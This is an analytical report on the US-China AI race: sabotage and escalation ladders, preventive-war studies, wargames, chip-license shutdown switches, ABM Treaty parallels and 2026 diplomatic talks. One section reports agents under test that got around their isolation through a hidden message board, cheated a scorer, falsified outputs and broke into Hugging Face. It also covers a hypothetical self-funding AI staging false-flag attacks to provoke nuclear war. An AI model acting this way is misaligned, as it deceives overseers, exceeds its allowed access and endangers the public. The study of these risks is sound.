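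Hendrycks and colleagues propose a much shorter ladder for AI, which runs from espionage up to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Open cyberattacks on this ladder might hit a datacenter's cooling system or a nearby power plant. If those failed, a state could bomb the datacenter, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make the order of these steps clear beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

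According to MIRI, escalating step by step gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether mild measures work before trying harsher ones. But each step takes time, which the attacker may not have if the rival's AI project is moving fast. Each step also warns the rival to protect whatever the attacker hasn't yet hit.

Moving from covert to open attacks crosses a threshold because a government can ignore sabotage that stays secret but not an open attack. During the Korean War, American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American ones and kept quiet about it, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war.

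Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in a 2019 survey experiment that Americans were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after an airstrike with similar effects. If leaders share that attitude, a state is less likely to provoke escalation by disabling a datacenter with software than with a missile, even if the outage lasts as long.

| Attacker's step | What the victim probably knows | What it can answer with | Why it might answer more harshly |
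|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Often nothing. If it finds the intruder, it may not know whether the aim was spying or sabotage | Removing the intruder, spying in return | It fears that the intruder has already planted something |
| Covert sabotage | That a training run failed, but perhaps not why | Restoring a saved copy, covert sabotage in return | It has no hidden access of its own |
| Open cyberattack | That someone attacked, and often who | A similar attack, sanctions | Its rival has too little computing to lose |
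| Physical strike | Usually who attacked, within hours | Strikes on datacenters or on the forces that attacked | It expects more strikes and wants to prevent them |
| Wider hostilities | That the conflict is no longer only about AI | Any weapon it has | It fears losing its nuclear forces |

The United States would have particular trouble retaliating in kind. Suppose, as before, that it has 70 units of frontier compute and China has 10. If China shut down half of the American total, the United States would lose 35 units, but it could take away at most 10 by shutting down every Chinese datacenter. To inflict an equal loss, it would have to attack something other than AI, such as ports or banks, which would take it directly to the top of the escalation ladder.

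### When a nuclear response becomes possible

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances," which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." It defined these attacks by their targets rather than by the weapons used. The listed targets included civilian populations and infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, nuclear forces, and the systems that command those forces or warn of an attack.

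The Biden administration's 2022 review was more restrained. It called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons, but kept the option of using them in extreme circumstances and said they also helped deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. The second Trump administration does not appear to have ruled out a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, though many American analysts doubt that it would keep the promise after a conventional attack on its nuclear forces.

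Corrupting a commercial training run would hardly meet the 2018 definition, and a nuclear response to it would be hard to believe. A winter blackout that killed hundreds of people would fit much better, as would an attack on a datacenter that helped the military detect missiles or communicate with its nuclear forces. A foreign state may not know which datacenters do such work, because cloud companies serve both military and commercial customers. An attack meant to stop an AI project could therefore look to Washington like an attack on its missile warning system.

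### The beliefs that favor an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine whether the race could lead a state to start a war. They consider four variables:

1. **The expected shift in power.** If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up. If AI improves itself and changes the military balance quickly, waiting looks more dangerous.
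2. **Whether an attack would work.** It is more likely to if the rival's project depends on a few exposed sites than if the rival has dispersed, hardened and duplicated its datacenters.
3. **What an attack would cost.** The main danger is a general war, which could leave the attacker as badly off as losing the race.
4. **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A state has more reason to attack now if it expects its rival to attack, or to make intolerable demands, once the rival is stronger.

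Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later version of their paper on when war is most likely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the odds rise further if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first.

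Supporters of MAIM want leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten sabotage, but taking it that seriously also makes a preventive war more likely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a similar dilemma in telling policymakers how powerful AI may become, although he notes that most people would find it crazy not to tell them.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the retitled version, repeats the finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep an AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This also fits MAIM poorly, because MAIM mainly predicts attacks by the state that is behind. The finding is plausible, because a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons, while a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly must risk war based on a forecast. If the finding is right, China would have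 to worry about an American attack after the race as well as during it.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish version of another study of preventive attacks, argues that uncertainty about AGI might increase the pressure on leaders to act, but might also discourage them from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

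### What players do in games

Tabletop exercises offer some evidence about how people would behave. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about two competing crash programs to build AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a major advantage to the first country to develop it recommended a more aggressive American response, even though it would require bypassing the government's normal decision process. This supports the link Burdette and Demelash draw between beliefs and attacks.

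Results from the games differ on whether sabotage leads to war. Abecassis calls the mutual sabotage in the games he describes stable, because both countries' projects slowed but continued. He had not yet seen a game where even physical strikes halted AI development. But Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in a well-known game about the AI race, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Both patterns could hold if governments tolerate sabotage while they still expect to compete, and turn to force when they think they are about to lose.

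Even a brief outage can leave leaders unsure what an attacker intends. *Red Kraken*, a wargame from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American ports and the businesses around them. A three-day disruption could delay military supplies while American leaders worked out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. A datacenter outage could raise the same question, especially if the armed forces used the models running there.

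Wargames are good at revealing options and disagreements that planners have missed. They cannot show how likely a war is, because the players do not bear the consequences of their decisions. They also cannot show whether sabotage would work, because the designers or referees decide how much damage it does. If strikes fail to stop AI development in a game, the result may reflect an assumption in the rules.

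### Accidents that look like attacks

Large training runs are often interrupted, even without sabotage. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. It traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Nearly all did little harm, but when tensions between rival states are high, any one of them could look like the start of an attack.

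Officials have suspected the wrong country of a cyberattack before. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into hundreds of American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators found that the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

### AI agents that look like a state

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other (METR 2026).

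According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up the message board on July 8. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using it, and they soon found a way to cheat on the test. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would disqualify obvious cheating, so they tried to make the cheating look legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked.

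According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out the attack.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI developer instead, the Chinese government would have seen hundreds of attackers working together from an American company's systems. If it had complained, OpenAI could have truthfully said it knew of no attack, but a guilty company would have said the same. METR and Redwood published their findings on August 26, about six weeks after the week they examined. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and China would not have had these unless OpenAI shared them.

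The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can mount what looks like an organized campaign with no government behind it, but much weaker evidence that they would try to frame a government. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified outputs, but the ones investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice, and Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

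*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises that put Americans in this position. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior national security officials. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials. The players learned that a cyberattack had disrupted vehicles, robots and utilities and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who was responsible. One week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

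The players' preferred responses to the two possible attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an uncontrolled AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. A country that mobilized against China and then learned that an AI was responsible would find it very hard to get that help.

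Players in the exercises leaned toward more aggressive responses when they did not know whether more attacks were coming. They also found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect datacenters and protecting military communications. But their ideas for fighting the AI included electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area and could look like the start of a war. Nobody played China, so the exercises don't show whether Beijing would have believed an American explanation.

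*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) considers an AI that causes such confusion on purpose. A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two others for its own benefit. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. Panda adds an AI agent that earns the money for its own computing and can therefore keep running without human help.

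If two nuclear powers tried to restrict the computing this agent relied on, it might benefit from setting them against each other. It could attack one and leave evidence pointing to the other, or send false messages between them during a crisis. Panda adds that even if investigators detected the agent, a frightened government might believe its rival controlled it.

No such self-funding agent is publicly known to exist. A fight over datacenters would also endanger an agent that depended on them, so the motive would be strongest for one running on a few chips at small, scattered sites. Panda's last possibility requires fewer assumptions, because the agent would not have to want a crisis. It could cause one through a clumsy attack made for some unrelated purpose. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a purpose unrelated to starting a crisis.

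### A failed training run becomes a crisis

Suppose an American company's largest training run collapses, and every copy saved in the previous two weeks is damaged. American intelligence puts the chance of Chinese sabotage at 10%. Engineers then find an unfamiliar login in the training system. They would expect to find one in 60% of sabotage cases, but also in 10% of ordinary failures, because large networks contain many odd records. The login therefore raises the chance of sabotage to 40%.

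In one scenario, an American AI datacenter fails, and the company that runs it changes its passwords and rebuilds its systems. China will soon lose any hidden access it has there, whether or not it caused the failure. China also notices the American alarm, expects retaliation and starts searching its own networks, which could end American access to Chinese datacenters. Both governments may only be protecting themselves, but each is giving the other less time to act before its access is gone.

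Suppose there is a 40% chance that China caused the shutdown, and investigators need two weeks to find out. Washington has access to Chinese datacenters that it can use to destroy equipment there, and this access has a 50% chance of lasting the two weeks. Destroying the equipment gains Washington 20 points if China is guilty but loses it 30 if China is innocent, because it would have started a conflict over an accident. Retaliating immediately is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 30 = −10 points. Waiting, and retaliating only if China is guilty and the access still works, is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 4 points.

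Waiting is therefore better, even though Washington may lose its chance to retaliate. Immediate retaliation would be the better choice only if Washington were more than 75% sure of China's guilt. That threshold would rise to 94% if the access had a 90% chance of lasting, and fall to 63% if it had only a 10% chance. The standard of proof is thus considerably lower when access is about to expire, but in this example 40% certainty is still too little.

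The risk of a Chinese attack could make retaliating immediately better than waiting. Suppose Washington would lose 40 points if China shut down American datacenters during the two weeks, and could prevent this by retaliating immediately. Doing so would be better if the chance of a Chinese attack was above 35%. But if China could still attack after the retaliation, waiting would still be better.

China faces similar choices, except that it knows whether it sabotaged the run. If it didn't, it will have trouble proving its innocence, because opening its hackers' records would expose their other operations. It may also see American preparations to retaliate and conclude that it should act first. A channel for discussing such incidents, like the one the RAND players wanted for dealing with a rogue AI, would be most useful at this point, before either side had done anything irreversible.

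### Whether a reversible shutdown is safer

Suppose Washington can also shut down the Chinese datacenters reversibly. This gains only 15 points if China is guilty, because China will eventually get its machines back. But it loses only 5 points if China is innocent, because Washington can restore the machines and apologize. The table shows how sure of China's guilt Washington would have to be to choose each response over waiting.

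| Chance that access lasts two weeks | Destructive attack, if it is the only option | Reversible shutdown, if both are available | Destructive attack, if both are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Above 94% | Never the best choice | Above 94% |
| 50% | Above 75% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |
| 10% | Above 63% | 28% to 83% | Above 83% |

Having a reversible option makes a shutdown more likely but a destructive one less likely. If Washington is 40% sure that the suspected country is guilty and its access has only a 10% chance of lasting, it uses the reversible shutdown immediately, with a 60% chance of hitting an innocent country. With only the destructive option, it would wait. One mistaken destructive attack does as much harm as six mistaken reversible ones, so the reversible option would do more harm overall only if it caused more than six mistaken shutdowns for each mistaken destructive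 attack it prevented.

Governments sometimes choose a milder option over a harsher one. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes shortly before they were due, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The incident did not lead to war at the time.

A reversible shutdown is safer only if the victim can tell that it is reversible. In the first hours of an outage, China might not know whether its chips were disabled temporarily or permanently, and it might retaliate as if the damage were permanent. An American announcement that the damage was temporary would help only if China believed it. An attacker could encrypt the data and later hand over the key, but the owner would still have to rebuild systems that an enemy had controlled.

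A state can't recover the time it loses during a shutdown, even if its machines are later restored. A state that expected AI to decide its rivalry might therefore respond to a long reversible shutdown much as it would to a destructive one.

Chip licenses would avoid some of these problems. With the 30-day licenses described earlier, a refusal takes at least 20 days to stop the chips. If Washington refused immediately and investigators cleared China two weeks later, Washington could resume the licenses before any chips stopped. Washington would also have less reason to hurry, because cleaning up a network would not remove its ability to refuse a license. China could refuse American licenses in return, but the two governments would still have time to settle the dispute before either lost any computing.

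## Negotiated and threatened vulnerability

Under negotiated vulnerability, a state agrees that a rival can shut down its frontier compute, in exchange for the same ability over the rival's. A state faces threatened vulnerability when the rival has this ability without the state's consent. Chip licenses would give two governments time to settle a dispute, but only if both had already agreed to install them.

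| | Threatened vulnerability | Negotiated vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Whatever the rival can reach, including power supplies that the public also uses | The computing that the agreement lists |
| Lawfulness | Destructive attacks are probably unlawful in peacetime | Lawful within the agreed terms, because the state has consented |
| Knowledge of the capability | The rival usually keeps its access secret | Both states know about it and can test it |
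| Collateral harm | Anywhere from almost none to deaths in a blackout | Loss of the services that ran on the stopped chips |
| Reversibility | Depends on the method | The chips can restart, though the lost time is gone |
| Durability | Lasts until the exposed state fixes the flaw or hardens its sites | Lasts until a party withdraws, cheats or replaces the chips |

A state under threat gains by closing every gap it finds in its defenses, while a state that has negotiated its vulnerability has a reason to leave the agreed gaps open, because its rival would respond to their closure by closing its own. However, negotiation requires consent, which a government determined to race may refuse to give. A rival can threaten that government without its consent.

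### Stages between a threat and a switch

Two states could move from threats to an agreed switch in stages:

1. Tacit restraint: each state leaves the other's datacenters alone and avoids projects that it thinks would provoke an attack. Neither promises anything, so each has to guess at the other's limits.
2. An agreement not to harden: each promises to keep its largest AI sites above ground and in known places.
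3. Inspections: each lets the other check what its large sites are doing.
4. A joint off-switch: each gives the other, or a body they both accept, a way to stop specified computing.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a joint off-switch under the name "multilateral maiming" but does not design one.

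Only the joint off-switch gives a state permission to stop a rival's computing. A state that promises not to bury its datacenters agrees to leave them vulnerable to attack, but its promise does not make a missile strike on them any more lawful.

### The ABM Treaty

The closest precedent for an agreement not to harden is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could defend only its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Both also agreed not to develop, test or deploy missile defenses at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol cut the two permitted areas to one per country. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States chose a silo field in North Dakota, and Congress voted to shut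 the system down in 1975, the year it became fully operational.

Soviet leaders had to be persuaded that cities should stay undefended. When Robert McNamara argued for limits on missile defenses at a 1967 summit, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defenses save lives. The Americans replied that each side would build more missiles to get past them. A partial defense could also reward a first strike. Suppose each country has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 100. If one country launches all its warheads, 900 get through. But if the other strikes first and destroys 900 of them on the ground, it can intercept the remaining 100.

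Each country checked compliance with its own satellites and other sensors, without inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide from them. A joint commission discussed suspected violations. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outward. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States could spend six years arguing because one radar did not change the nuclear balance, whereas an illegal training run might be over in three months.

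In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended in June 2002. He wanted defenses against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons as a response to American missile defenses.

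The treaty mostly recorded a vulnerability that already existed. In 1972 neither country could have stopped a large attack, even without the treaty. The vulnerability also outlasted the treaty, since by 2017 the United States had only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, against well over a thousand deployed Russian warheads. But the treaty discouraged both countries from trying to escape this vulnerability, and each could plan its forces without assuming that the other would soon have a nationwide missile defense.

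Like the ABM Treaty, an agreement not to harden datacenters would preserve an existing vulnerability, if the datacenters really are exposed, which critics of MAIM dispute. A joint off-switch would create a new vulnerability, which could disappear with the agreement. The ABM Treaty is therefore weaker evidence for a switch than for a ban on hardening. It limited what each side could build, whereas a switch would require each side to install a device that its rival controls.

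### Whether threats lead to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence is an "organic pathway toward cooperation." In their view, states won't hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage gives them one. Wary rivals would also reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. Sabotage could enforce an agreement at first, and inspections could later replace some espionage.

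The history of the ABM Treaty gives this argument some support. The Nixon administration justified its missile defense program partly as a bargaining chip, and the Soviet Union accepted limits while that program was under way. But the United States was threatening to build defenses, not to attack.

MIRI's David Abecassis calls the path from threats to inspections circular, because a state may need inspections to know when to carry out its threat. He adds that a rival would have reason to resist a threat against anything unrelated to dangerous AI, and that anything the rival revealed under such pressure would need the closest scrutiny.

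However, a state needs much less evidence to demand an inspection than to attack. In the earlier monitoring example, only 32% of alarms were real. Suppose a state asks to inspect the site after each alarm, and every guilty rival refuses but only 10% of innocent ones do. A refusal would then raise the chance of a real violation from 32% to about 82%. If 60% of innocent rivals refused, perhaps to protect trade secrets, a refusal would raise it to only about 44%. A refusal is informative mainly where inspections are routine, and an agreement is more likely than a threat to make them routine.

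The nuclear powers avoided the circle by first limiting things they could already see. Their 1972 agreements relied on satellites, and they did not accept regular on-site inspections of each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The equivalent for AI would be to start with chip factories and large datacenters, as MIRI recommends. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that earlier red lines might be necessary. Abecassis's objection is strong against a threat tied to an intelligence recursion, which is hard to see from outside, but much weaker against one tied to the number of chips at a known site.

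### Restraint without threats

Mazarr would rather give up the threat of sabotage than use it to bargain. He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium, and it has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and about accidents and misuse.
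3. It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
4. It makes its AI sites and the rest of society much harder to disrupt, and keeps the ability to retaliate in many ways.

Mazarr concedes that trust is too low for promises alone to solve the problem. China could not check whether American hackers had left its networks. He relies mainly on resilience, which should make an attack less tempting whether or not anyone believes the promises.

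Mazarr's strategy is almost the reverse of negotiated vulnerability. Each state would limit what it does to its rival while protecting itself as well as it can. He considers "enforced limits" a poor fit for the dangers he expects, which are a growing series of separate incidents, some from misuse and some from AI that causes harm by itself, rather than one sudden shift in power. If he is right, resilience would address most of the danger without risking a war. But if a recursion produced superintelligence within months, his strategy would give neither state a way to stop the other's project. It would also do little for a government that feared its rival would lose control of its AI, beyond helping it withstand the consequences.

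The two approaches are partly compatible. The United States and China could promise not to sabotage each other and still install a joint off-switch, which would give each a lawful alternative to the attacks it had given up.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further than mutual vulnerability. It would halt the race to superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on an executive council that could later admit others.

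The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

| Size of training run | Rule | Roughly what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | Up to ten H100 chips for a month |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Ten to a thousand H100s for a month |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | More than a thousand H100s for a month |

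The last column assumes that each chip achieves about 40% of its maximum speed. The limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the prohibited amount of computing, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods get more capability from the same amount of computing every year. For the same reason, the draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the research ban.

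The coalition would check the computing limits by finding existing AI chips, gathering them in monitored facilities and tracking new ones from the factory. It would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, spying, electricity data and inspections at short notice. People could keep using existing models, so monitors would have to tell whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

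They would have to do this quickly. If all of Horinger's capacity, equal to about 81,000 H100s, were used for one run at the same efficiency, it would reach the prohibited amount in less than nine hours. A chip license that takes 20 to 30 days to expire could not prevent that, but it could stop the violator from using those chips for the next run.

The draft provides for export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment against a violator, then ordinary pressure such as sanctions and visa bans, and finally disruption of the superintelligence project "if needed." These measures are better suited to use against a small state than against either leader of the coalition. If China broke the agreement, a council of China and the United States could hardly authorize action against it. The United States would have to act alone, much as it would under MAIM, although it would have better evidence and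 would know where China's chips were.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, delay some of AI's benefits, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist, and propose smaller steps toward it.

### Who can pull the switch

A joint off-switch could let either state stop the computing alone or require both to consent. Suppose each state has a 5% chance in any year of mistakenly wanting to stop it, and these mistakes are independent. If either state can stop it alone, the chance of a wrongful stop is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75% a year. If both must consent, it is 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 0.25%. But requiring both to consent would let a state that breaks the agreement block the shutdown of its own computing.

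| Who can stop the computing | Wrongful stop within a year | Wrongful stop within ten years | Can a violator block a justified stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state | 9.75% | 64% | No |
| Both states together | 0.25% | 2.5% | Yes |
| Any two of the two states and a neutral body | 0.73% | 7% | Only if the neutral body supports it |

The table assumes that the neutral body makes mistakes as often as the states do. It also understates the danger of joint mistakes, because one false report could fool both governments. If half of each state's mistakes coincided with the other's, the rule requiring both states would produce a wrongful stop in 2.5% of years instead of 0.25%.

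Over a century, letting either state order a shutdown alone would cause wrongful stops in about 9.5 more years than requiring both to agree. Suppose one state cheats in 2% of years and the other would stop it 80% of the time if it could act alone. That would prevent 1.6 violations over the century. Letting either state act is then better if an unstopped violation does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful stop. Anyone who thinks a violation could lead to a catastrophe would easily consider that condition met. A compromise would let one state stop the computing for a few days and require the neutral body's approval for anything longer.

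From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that could not launch a nuclear attack unless a British officer and an American officer each turned a key, so either could prevent a launch. Chips that need a license from each of two rival governments would work the same way. But Britain and the United States were allies and wanted the missiles for the same purpose.

A switch that required both states to agree would still be useful if an AI escaped its developer's control, because the government of the country where it was running would probably want to stop it too.

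### Whether a switch would survive a crisis

A state might accept a rival's shutdown switch in calm times but try to remove it when it feared war. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, during a dispute with the United States, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras after the agency's board criticized it. A state would have even more reason to remove a device that could stop its computers than one that could only record activity.

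Suppose a state in a crisis thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival will pull the switch, in which case the state would lose 50 points. If it leaves the switch in place, it loses 15 points on average. If it starts removing the switch and the rival notices in time, the rival has an 80% chance of pulling it at once. Removal is therefore better only if the rival has less than a 37.5% chance of noticing in time. If the state instead thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival will pull a switch left in place, removal is better if the chance of noticing in time is below 75%.

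A switch is therefore most likely to survive if removing it is slow and visible. The ABM Treaty had this advantage because a national missile defense would have taken years to build and needed huge, visible radars. Thousands of licensing circuits inside each chip would be slow to remove, whereas a company could quickly delete a check from its own software. But the treaty example offers no way to protect a switch once a state is nearly certain that its rival will use it.

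Exempting military computing would make leaders less afraid of the switch, since they could still defend the country after a shutdown. But the exemption would have to be small, or a state could train a frontier model on the exempt chips.

The length of notice for withdrawal also matters. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, which was short compared with the time needed to build a missile defense. But six months is about as long as the American lead in AI, so the United States could lose that lead if it stopped for the whole notice period while its rival cheated. If states could withdraw immediately, though, one could start a forbidden training run before anyone could respond.

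### States outside the bargain

A two-party agreement would give other countries time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect that the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

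The ABM Treaty benefited third states such as Britain and France, whose small nuclear forces might have become useless against a strong Soviet defense. The United States withdrew from the treaty because of missiles held by states that had never signed it. An AI agreement might end in a similar way if a third country's project made the United States or China want to resume its own.

Some states would gain nothing from a switch that only the United States and China controlled. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An agreement that improved security at American and Chinese datacenters could lead Russia to prefer war, unless it also convinced Russia that neither country was building superintelligence.

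Datacenters in other countries also complicate the bargain. If an American company trained its models in the UAE, the UAE would have to let China shut down chips on Emirati territory, because China might otherwise suspect that American companies were moving forbidden work abroad.

### Where the talks stand

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but neither has publicly proposed a joint off-switch. At their first formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

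After President Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and President Xi had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

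ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the purpose of the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI." China's State Council used the same words, except that it wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI," Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In these texts, both governments promised "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither promised to limit AI development, leave the other country's datacenters alone or allow inspections.

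Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the American text does not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control," a description he would presumably apply to a treaty body that could shut down American chips. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there was still no public information in mid-November about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

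At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The memorandum could help if one country suspected the other of sabotaging a training run, provided that officials used the military and AI channels together.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain "under human control," while Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence." The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their overall relationship. The account does not mention the AI dialogue session due that month.

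The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the official Chinese account does not mention one.

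None of this amounts to negotiated vulnerability, or even to an agreement not to harden. The incident channel could still make mistaken shutdowns less likely, because a government could ask about a suspicious event before responding to it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed the ABM Treaty nine years later. Governments may not have that long with AI. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

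*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips just before the summit. An exchange of chip licenses would require the two governments to cooperate on the technology that Washington is trying hardest to keep from China.
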